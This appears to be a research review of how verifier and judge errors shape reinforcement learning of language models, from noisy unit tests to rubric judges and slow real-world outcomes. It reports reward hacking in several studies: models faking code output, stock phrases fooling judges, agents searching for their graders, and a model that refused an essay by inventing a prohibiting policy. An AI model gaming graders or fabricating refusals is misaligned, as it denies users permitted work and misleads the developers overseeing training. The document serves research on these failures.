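If J is above zero, the solve rate rises towards 100%, more slowly when J is small. If J is zero, the rewards favour neither correct nor wrong attempts, and the solve rate only drifts. If J is below zero, wrong attempts receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, and the solve rate falls towards zero. So as long as J is positive, random errors should affect how fast a model learns but not its final solve rate.

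This is consistent with the same high-J verifier having a precision of only 15% on hard problems, because that precision is for a single round and the loop can be repeated. Suppose a model with a 1% solve rate learns to imitate its accepted attempts exactly. Its solve rate rises to 15%. It then makes new attempts, the verifier makes new random errors, and the next two rounds raise the solve rate to 77% and 98%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by τ/f, which is 18. The solve rate keeps rising only if the errors are new each time. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, every wrong answer left after the first round is one that it accepts, and the solve rate stays at 15%.

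Rad's team tested the theory by flipping rewards at random while training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
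| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory, including the collapse just below zero. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would have caught up.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, possibly in part because GRPO divides by σ. At a solve rate of 13%, σ is about 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives, so the division amplifies the signal more than twice as much in the run with only false negatives.

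Experiments with more noise have produced mixed results. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Qwen results on this test warrant caution because a related model improved on it with random rewards. But the model learned nothing when the researchers flipped half the rewards, which makes J zero, so the information left in the rewards at 40% must have mattered.

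In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning. Whether a model collapses seems to depend on its existing ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably well in mathematics under misleading rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing useful from them. On some logic tasks that suited both models, both improved even with random rewards.

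How errors are distributed within groups matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt has the same reward. If all 16 attempts in a group are wrong, flipping all their rewards leaves the rewards equal, but flipping just one gives that wrong attempt an advantage of +3.87.

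Noise can also permanently lower a model's final accuracy when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that noise weakens the push from the rewards, so the penalty's pull balances it at a lower accuracy. Another study from the survey used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

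### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from their 58 studies is that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. Random errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct, while systematic errors depend on some other property of the attempt or the question, such as its format or subject. A generator can exploit a systematic false positive if it can learn to produce the property that triggers the error.

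When the verifier makes mistakes, training can raise the reward without improving the intended skill, which researchers call reward hacking. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples, but the verifier checked only the labels. Models learned to list each example's label instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

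In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested each kind of error separately by adding it to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the right answer to each problem, so the team could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

False negatives mostly caused delays. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and then improved as usual. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

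False positives were worse. One verifier accepted answers that were close to the truth. By about the 50th of 500 training steps, almost every attempt passed, so the rewards no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones and accuracy levelled off. Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect verifier.

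A model that began with "Certainly" could still solve the problem properly, but a model rewarded for "python" started writing code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira's team measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common before training and appeared in worse-than-average attempts led to collapse, while common phrases from better-than-average attempts led to a plateau. Rare phrases from bad attempts faded because the correct rewards outweighed them before the model had learned to use them.

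Verifiers built for real use have produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which over 94% of a model's outputs turned into a single stock phrase that a language-model judge tended to approve. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed. Models can also learn to exploit a verifier from their training data. In one study, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began to exploit the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. In some 2026 evaluations, AI agents searched for the code that graded them.

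### Systematic errors that do less harm

Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) as the reward in one run and the extra tests (about a hundred per task) in the other. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but on tasks held back from training the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

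The model also didn't learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. Their share of the rewarded attempts stayed flat during training, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The result probably differs from the "python" experiment because a word that always earns a reward is reinforced on every problem, while a wrong program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help on the next. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share still hadn't grown when Zhang extended training from 400 steps to 800. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might still find a weakness that many test suites share.

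Wrong answer keys fall in between. One study in the survey replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. When a question's key is wrong, correct answers fail and a wrong answer the model already favours passes, so J is negative for that question even if the average across questions is positive.

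The results so far give this rough picture:

| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance flips some rewards | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
| False negatives the model can avoid | The verifier rejects one answer format | Delay |
| False negatives the model can't avoid | The verifier rejects every answer in one subject | No progress in that subject |
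| False positives limited to single problems | One task has weak tests | Inflated reward, little change in accuracy |
| Wrong answer key | The key contains a mistake the model often makes | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Exploitable, compatible with correct work | A harmless opening word earns a reward | Plateau |
| Exploitable, in conflict with correct work | A bad habit earns a reward | Collapse |

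### Why error rates measured before training can mislead

Choosing the verifier that makes the fewest errors on a sample of attempts can lead to a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a verifier that accepted answers a little above or below the truth. When they narrowed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate. The one-sided errors seem to have taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

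A verifier's error rate also changes with the attempts it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter, so its average error rate would be a poor guide to its errors on either quarter.

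During training, a rising reward can hide falling accuracy. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of attempts and 10% of those are wrong. True accuracy is 45%. If training raises the acceptance rate to 80% but half of the accepted attempts are now wrong, accuracy has dropped to 40%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Let A be the acceptance rate and h the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. Accuracy is then A(1 − h), and it falls whenever:

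A × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of A)

They also identify a feedback loop. As h grows, wrong attempts supply more of the training signal, which tends to increase h further.

Training records alone, however detailed, can't reliably show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Two versions of a task could use the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in the first and some wrong in the second. The same attempts earn the same rewards in both, so the model changes in the same way and the training records are identical. Moya and colleagues prove from this that no alarm based only on those records can tell the two apart, so the developer needs another source of information about correctness. An alarm that draws on prior knowledge of what cheating looks like may work well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

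Running more detailed tests before training can still be useful. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80, which tasks would later have wrong programs rewarded, but it did not predict whether those rewards would do any harm.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened a verifier in seven ways, using an artificial setting where they could compute the true reward exactly, and saw four types of outcome. They could predict which type would follow by auditing which attempts the verifier would wrongly favour and the direction of its errors, then doing a short trial run to see how often the reward reached its maximum. This fits with Egashira's findings, because the audit measures the pattern of the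 errors and not just the average rate.

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows τ and f, and the errors are random, simple algebra can remove the bias. The corrected reward is:

r′ = (r − f)/J

If 40% of rewards are flipped at random, f is 0.4 and J is 0.2, so a reward of 1 becomes 3 and a reward of 0 becomes −2. Correct attempts then average 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the two possible rewards are now 5 apart instead of 1, so the developer needs more attempts to detect the difference between the averages. GRPO's scaling would cancel the correction, so the developer has to apply the correction after the scaling.

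A variant needs only the verifier's false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of the rejected attempts to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this variant scored 31.2 in a test with planted formatting errors, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real answer checkers, corrections of this kind added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The variant failed on answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody in the survey had tested either version against an exploitable error.

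Another approach is to learn only from the verdicts the developer can trust, which for unit tests are the failures. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. It penalizes a rejected attempt less once that attempt is less likely than it was under the starting model. It also weights each problem's attempts by the share that passed, so it ignores problems where every attempt failed.

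Averaged over five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics, this method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. A simpler method that also emphasises failures reached 50.7%, so not all of the gain depends on the new design. Pass@16 may also overstate the method's benefit, because Chen and colleagues found that penalising failures helps to keep a model's solutions varied, which makes it more likely that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

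### Better verifiers and repaired tests

The most obvious remedy is a more accurate verifier. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, having a small model review the answers that a rule-based checker rejects typically added 2 to 3 points and lengthened training by 6% for one system and about 26% for another. Replacing the checker with a much more accurate model added only 0.8 points in one study. The theory makes this small gain less surprising, since most of the errors these verifiers correct are false negatives, which mainly delay learning.

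Developers can also try to make a verifier model harder to exploit. One group retrained a judge on the exploits they had found. This cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen before. But a new search found other exploits that still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Repairing the tests can take comparatively little effort. Zhang estimates that fixing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewards MBPP gives to wrong programs. Another project from the survey used an automatic loop to repair 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. For agents that use software tools, tightening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% without making the agents less successful. These repairs cover only the weaknesses that somebody has looked for. In Zhang's experiment, better tests made the reward more accurate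 but didn't improve the model much.

### Occasional access to a trusted check

A developer may have a reliable verifier that costs too much to use on every attempt. Egashira's team switched to their perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it at one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted every attempt, so the models learned almost entirely from the steps that used the perfect one.

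Adding a reliable check to an error-prone verifier doesn't always help. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports experiments that combined learned scores for each reasoning step with a check against the true answer on 10% of the data. The combination didn't consistently improve the final results or delay reward hacking, and in one run the hacking started earlier.

Moya and colleagues run trusted checks on only some of the attempts that the verifier has accepted. They use the results to adjust each update so that correct attempts become more likely and accepted errors less likely. In their language-model experiment, accuracy fell as the reward rose, and the checks reversed the fall. The adjustment has to outweigh the effect of the faulty rewards.

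The cost of checking depends heavily on which attempts are checked. In the earlier example, an attempt costs one cent, a human check costs five dollars, and 2% of attempts succeed. Having a person check a tenth of all attempts adds 50 cents per attempt and makes the data about 50 times as expensive. Having a person check 1% of the accepted attempts adds only five cents to an example that costs about 50 cents. At these prices, human audits of accepted work are affordable, but the schedules in Egashira's experiment would need an automatic trusted check, such as a larger test suite.

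## Writing and judgement graded by models and rubrics

For an essay, a strategy memo or a piece of personal advice, even a lengthy human check may not settle how good the work is. Suppose a model writes a two-page memo recommending that a company start selling in Germany. One director likes it because it is short, and another rejects it because it skips the risks. If the memo has strong evidence but a muddled argument, a single score would hide that. If it contains 30 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes two and a half hours, while the model needed perhaps a minute to write the memo. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that his main remaining doubt about AI progress over the next ten years concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel.

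Developers therefore use learned judges for such tasks, often with a rubric, and this grading can fail in two ways. Suppose the rubric for the memo requires a price comparison with three competitors. If the judge passes a memo that names three competitors but gives no prices, it has misapplied the rubric, and a better judge would fix the problem. But a memo could also meet every criterion while relying on an invented market figure that no criterion covers. The fault is then in the rubric, and even a judge that applies it perfectly would pass the memo.

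### Reward models trained on preferences

The oldest of these judges is the reward model from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers by predicting what people would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a generator trains hard against such a score. Asking people throughout the experiment would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised a generator against one of these smaller models, that model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

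Let d be the square root of the KL measure of how far the generator has drifted from its starting point. The gold score R followed these curves:

picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the reward model helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula based on results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

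Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Penalizing drift had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given amount of drift.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra comparisons can help. In their model, the improvement in true quality is at most:

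σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL drift the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The proof assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, which is too pessimistic for a network that generalises. But the predicted curve also explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, so buying more human judgements helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

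### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists in advance the reasons to prefer an answer, so a judge can check them one at a time, whereas a preference label records only which answer somebody preferred. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one "pitfall" to avoid. In one version of the method, these categories have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward is:

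reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights add up to 5.3. A dangerous answer that uses the patient's figures correctly but recommends all 780 units meets one essential and one important criterion, so it scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version worked better in most of the team's tests.

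The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had to do | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Give a score guided by a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the bottom row, the rubric was written using the reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8. A rubric alone and a reference answer alone helped about equally, and the best result came from using both. The method therefore only partly avoids the problem with answer keys, since somebody still has to answer the question first.

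OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases. The team also found relative gains of up to 7% over plain scoring on a multiple-choice science test, which are harder to attribute to those biases.

### How a generator exploits a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a later team that included Gunjal, examined this judge more closely. They trained the same kind of generator with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had a panel of three frontier models check the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to pass, and counted a new pass as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

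| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives before training, medicine | 10.3% of verdicts | 4.8% of verdicts |
| False positives before training, science | 19.8% of verdicts | 5.5% of verdicts |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no rise |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no rise |

The false-positive figures are shares of all verdicts, so the weak judge passed more than 10.3% of the medical criteria that an answer had failed to meet. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit that the generator was learning to get from the weak judge was undeserved. The HealthBench score of the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the generator trained with the strong judge kept improving. Generators with 14 and 32 billion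 parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge passed a criterion when the answer met only part of it. For example, one of the bicarbonate criteria asks for both the calculation and the reduced dose, and a judge might pass an answer that gives only the calculation. In the second, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in the third, for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, in nearly the same proportions, which suggests it has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

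The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Its members agreed with medical and science experts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and models can make the same mistakes as each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

### When the rubric misses what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for faults in the rubrics themselves. They had the panel compare answers from the medical generator trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

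On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. A likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts a good answer needs but not every false statement an answer might make, so the model could gain marks by writing more.

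The panel judged without a rubric, but its instructions were to score conciseness and to mark down long lists that contained errors. A panel with different instructions might have rated the longer answers higher. Even so, accurate grading against these rubrics rewarded answers that the same models rated as less accurate without them.

Gunjal's team tested an obvious remedy, negative criteria, and found that removing these "pitfalls" from their rubrics made no difference to the score. They suspect that a model writing a rubric can't anticipate the mistakes another model will make. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the generator isn't graded on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts.

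### Judges that reason first

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is a better source of rewards when it reasons about an answer before scoring it. They used GPT-OSS-120B, also Mahmoud's strong judge, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen models to predict its scores, either directly or after learning to imitate its reasoning, and then used these models as judges to supply rewards for training other models.

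Generators learned to get nearly perfect scores from every judge that scored directly, while the gold judge's scores for them collapsed. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed this. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the generators still exploited it.

The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. One with 8 billion parameters had an agreement score of 89.3, almost the same as that of the judge with rubrics, yet the gold scores of its generators kept rising. Agreement measured before training was therefore a poor guide to what the judge would do in training.

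Liu and colleagues then read the answers. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama model trained with a reasoning judge refused to write it, added an end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that prohibited such essays. The model used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge still gave it high scores after several attempts to warn against the strategy in the judge's instructions.

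The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model won 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Two other generators trained the same way didn't do as well, so this success may depend on the starting model.

Reasoning also uses up much of the compute that a learned judge would otherwise save. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, compared with 43 for a version that reasoned briefly and agreed less with the gold judge. Liu's team used 32 GPUs to train each generator and another 32 to run the judge. Judges that compared answers in pairs took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of attempts.

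### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some methods avoid a judge by using the generator's own probabilities. Gupta and Joshi describe one called VeriFree. The developer supplies a question and a reference answer, and the generator writes its reasoning. The reward is the probability that the generator would then give exactly the reference answer. If that probability is 0.3, an exact-match check would give a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts, so the two rewards have the same average when only one answer is correct. Computing the probability takes little extra computation because the model only has to process the reference answer.

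Multiplying token probabilities works poorly for long answers. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and a tenth has 0.01, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.004. Another method, RLPR, uses the average of the token probabilities as the reward, which is 0.81 in this example. On general questions, this reward scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based check and 69% for a model acting as verifier.

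These rewards still undervalue correct paraphrases. A model that is likely to write "heart attack" may give a low probability to "myocardial infarction", which means the same thing. The problem is manageable when answers are a few words long. But a prompt can have countless good essays as answers, so the probability of one reference essay would mostly measure how closely the model's plan happened to resemble that essay.

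### A verifier for proofs in ordinary language

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a more promising case for a learned judge. No simple program can check them, but experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, and a critic can point to the exact step that fails. The DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier, which Shao and colleagues trained on experts' scores, had this reward:

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

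To discourage the verifier from inventing flaws, the team multiplied its reward by a score from a second model, the meta-verifier. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, though the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

The generator also tended to declare its proofs correct when asked to write and assess them in one go, even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. A generator that submits a proof that scores zero can still earn 0.24 by explaining what is wrong with it, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

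As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao's team replaced the human labels with many separate analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof got a 1. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. If one analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a mistake, 64 independent ones would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, though analyses by the same model tend to miss the same things.

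The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. This is the best evidence that training against a learned judge can produce real ability on a task without a short answer. The training needed expert labels to start and a lot of compute to continue.

Other proof systems have had problems that this result doesn't rule out. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attacking open problems, reports that models sometimes proved a slightly different statement, for example by adding an assumption or covering only a special case, so a valid proof could still fail to answer the question. It also reports that a single checker with too many things to look for tended to miss critical errors. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains on a wider range of proofs, with people auditing the data, but rewards its verifier only for the final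 verdict, so the verifier can give made-up reasons without losing reward.

### Can better judges keep up?

One view is that better judges and finer rubrics are steadily making open-ended tasks trainable. Gunjal's HealthBench scores and DeepSeekMath-V2 support this view. So do Mahmoud's experiments, in which a strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges at most 81% accurate made a generator worse, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining rubrics for open questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

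Developers can also make an existing judge more accurate by averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the likeliest one. A judge might give one answer a 60% chance of deserving a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another answer 90% and 10%. Both answers get a 7 if only the likeliest score counts, but their averages are 7.4 and 7.1. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) found that averaging over 20 possible scores raised a judge's accuracy at picking the better of two attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria raised it to 78.3%, from about 76% for any one of them. These were computer tasks with a known outcome, so the gains may not carry over to essays. As a training reward in mathematics, the method improved efficiency by only about 10%.

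The opposing view is that no learned judge stays reliable under enough optimisation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues this for any fixed judge. In one of its experiments, training against a fixed reward model raised the score that model gave, while the true reward, measured by running programs, fell by 90%. Gao's curves and Liu's fake refusals also support this view. Liu's result weakens the case for Mahmoud's strong judge too, because the refusals fooled the same model. Mahmoud's main runs ended by about step 475, whereas Liu's generators usually needed 700 to 1,000 steps to find their strategy. The two set-ups differ too much to compare step for step, but a judge that stays reliable in a short run may still fail in a longer one.

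A generator does not always find every flaw in its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see which ones a generator would exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that generators exploited six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An agent that audited the training runs caught all six cases, which would let a developer stop training and repair the judge.

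On this evidence, a learned judge can support a limited amount of training, and a stronger judge can support more. Training beyond that limit requires new, trustworthy labels. In the *Proof-Carrying Cognition* experiment, repeatedly updating the reward model with true results for 10% of the attempts made the final true reward six times as high as with a fixed model. The true results came from running programs, which costs little. For an essay or a memo, they would have to come from readers, who charge for their time and don't always agree.

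## Experiments and actions that take time to check

Some tasks have outcomes that nobody disputes but that take weeks or years to arrive, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure in a trial or whether a company makes a profit. It is hard to get enough of these results to train on.

### How many results a day

If a test of a program takes ten seconds, 1,000 processors can run 8.64 million tests a day. If an assay, such as a measurement of whether a compound kills bacteria, takes a week, a laboratory that can run 1,000 at a time gets about 143 results a day. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. The processors could check that many in 15 hours, while the laboratory would need about a century.

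If an assay takes a week, more laboratories would produce more results a day, but each result would still take a week. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps. If every step had to wait a week for results, the run would last 200 years. A run with a tenth as many steps, and more results in each, would still take 20 years.

### Working out what caused a result

Slow results are often noisy too. Suppose one sales pitch wins 10% of customers and another wins 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a company would have to try each pitch on nearly 700 customers. It could easily send that many emails, but it could not make that many bids to build bridges.

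Results can also be confounded when something else changes at the same time. A shop that raises its prices in the month its only rival closes will probably make more money, and a model trained on that result might learn that raising prices works. Coding tasks avoid this problem because every attempt starts from an identical container.

A long delay makes the cause even harder to identify, because many actions come before each result. Suppose a company makes 20 yes-or-no decisions a year and then sees one profit figure. Even if luck played no part and profit were a fixed amount plus a separate effect for each decision, there would be 21 unknowns, and finding them all would take at least 21 years of results. Real decisions also affect one another, and a decision that was right in the first year may be wrong by the tenth.

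### Grindability and computer use

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a replayable simulator that behaves the same way every time. This is close to Karpathy's requirement that an environment be resettable and efficient. Patel thinks grindability is necessary because models learn inefficiently during training, and a model that could learn from three attempts wouldn't need a thousand identical copies of a task. In *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, Rodriguez (2026) likewise treats verifiability as one of several properties that a domain needs, and thinks mathematics, code and board games have done well because they have all of them.

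Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It is usually easy to check whether the model succeeded, for example whether it ordered an item. Yet Patel observed that models were improving much more slowly at computer use than at coding. He argues that this is because a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout without Amazon detecting and blocking them. He also mentions that pre-training includes less high-quality visual data and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Either could also help explain the slow progress, which is therefore consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it.

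Developers get around the problem by copying the applications. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including WebArena, which recreates working websites, and AppWorld, which simulates a set of apps with fictitious users. Developers can restore a copy after every attempt, but good copies have been expensive to build. Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can build accurate copies themselves, and points out that building the copies is also good practice for them in coding.

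Safety is another reason to use copies. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it no longer trains its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according to press reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Computer-use scores rose quickly in 2026. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a virtual desktop, and gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* puts the human score at 72.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the leading system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). On the harder OSWorld 2.0, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes a task, although on a subset of tasks that work without the internet.

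The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit, and agents finish far fewer tasks completely. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without, on a modified version of the tasks. Another agent scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without, at $15.70 per task. At that price, 64 attempts at one task would cost about $1,000.

This progress is consistent with Patel's argument, because developers can now train computer use on resettable machines. But the benchmarks also run on such machines, so they are weaker evidence of how well it works on live websites, which change without warning and where mistakes can't always be undone.

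### Businesses, lawsuits and laboratories

A developer can copy a shopping site but not the customers who decide whether a product is worth buying. Patel therefore thinks that running a business, winning a court case and winning an election are much harder to train on. Each attempt takes place in the real world, may last years, and can't be repeated with one action changed. A model that loses a lawsuit can't argue the same case again before the same jury to see whether a different opening statement would have won. It could practise in mock trials, but another model would have to play the jury, with all the weaknesses of a model trained to grade outputs.

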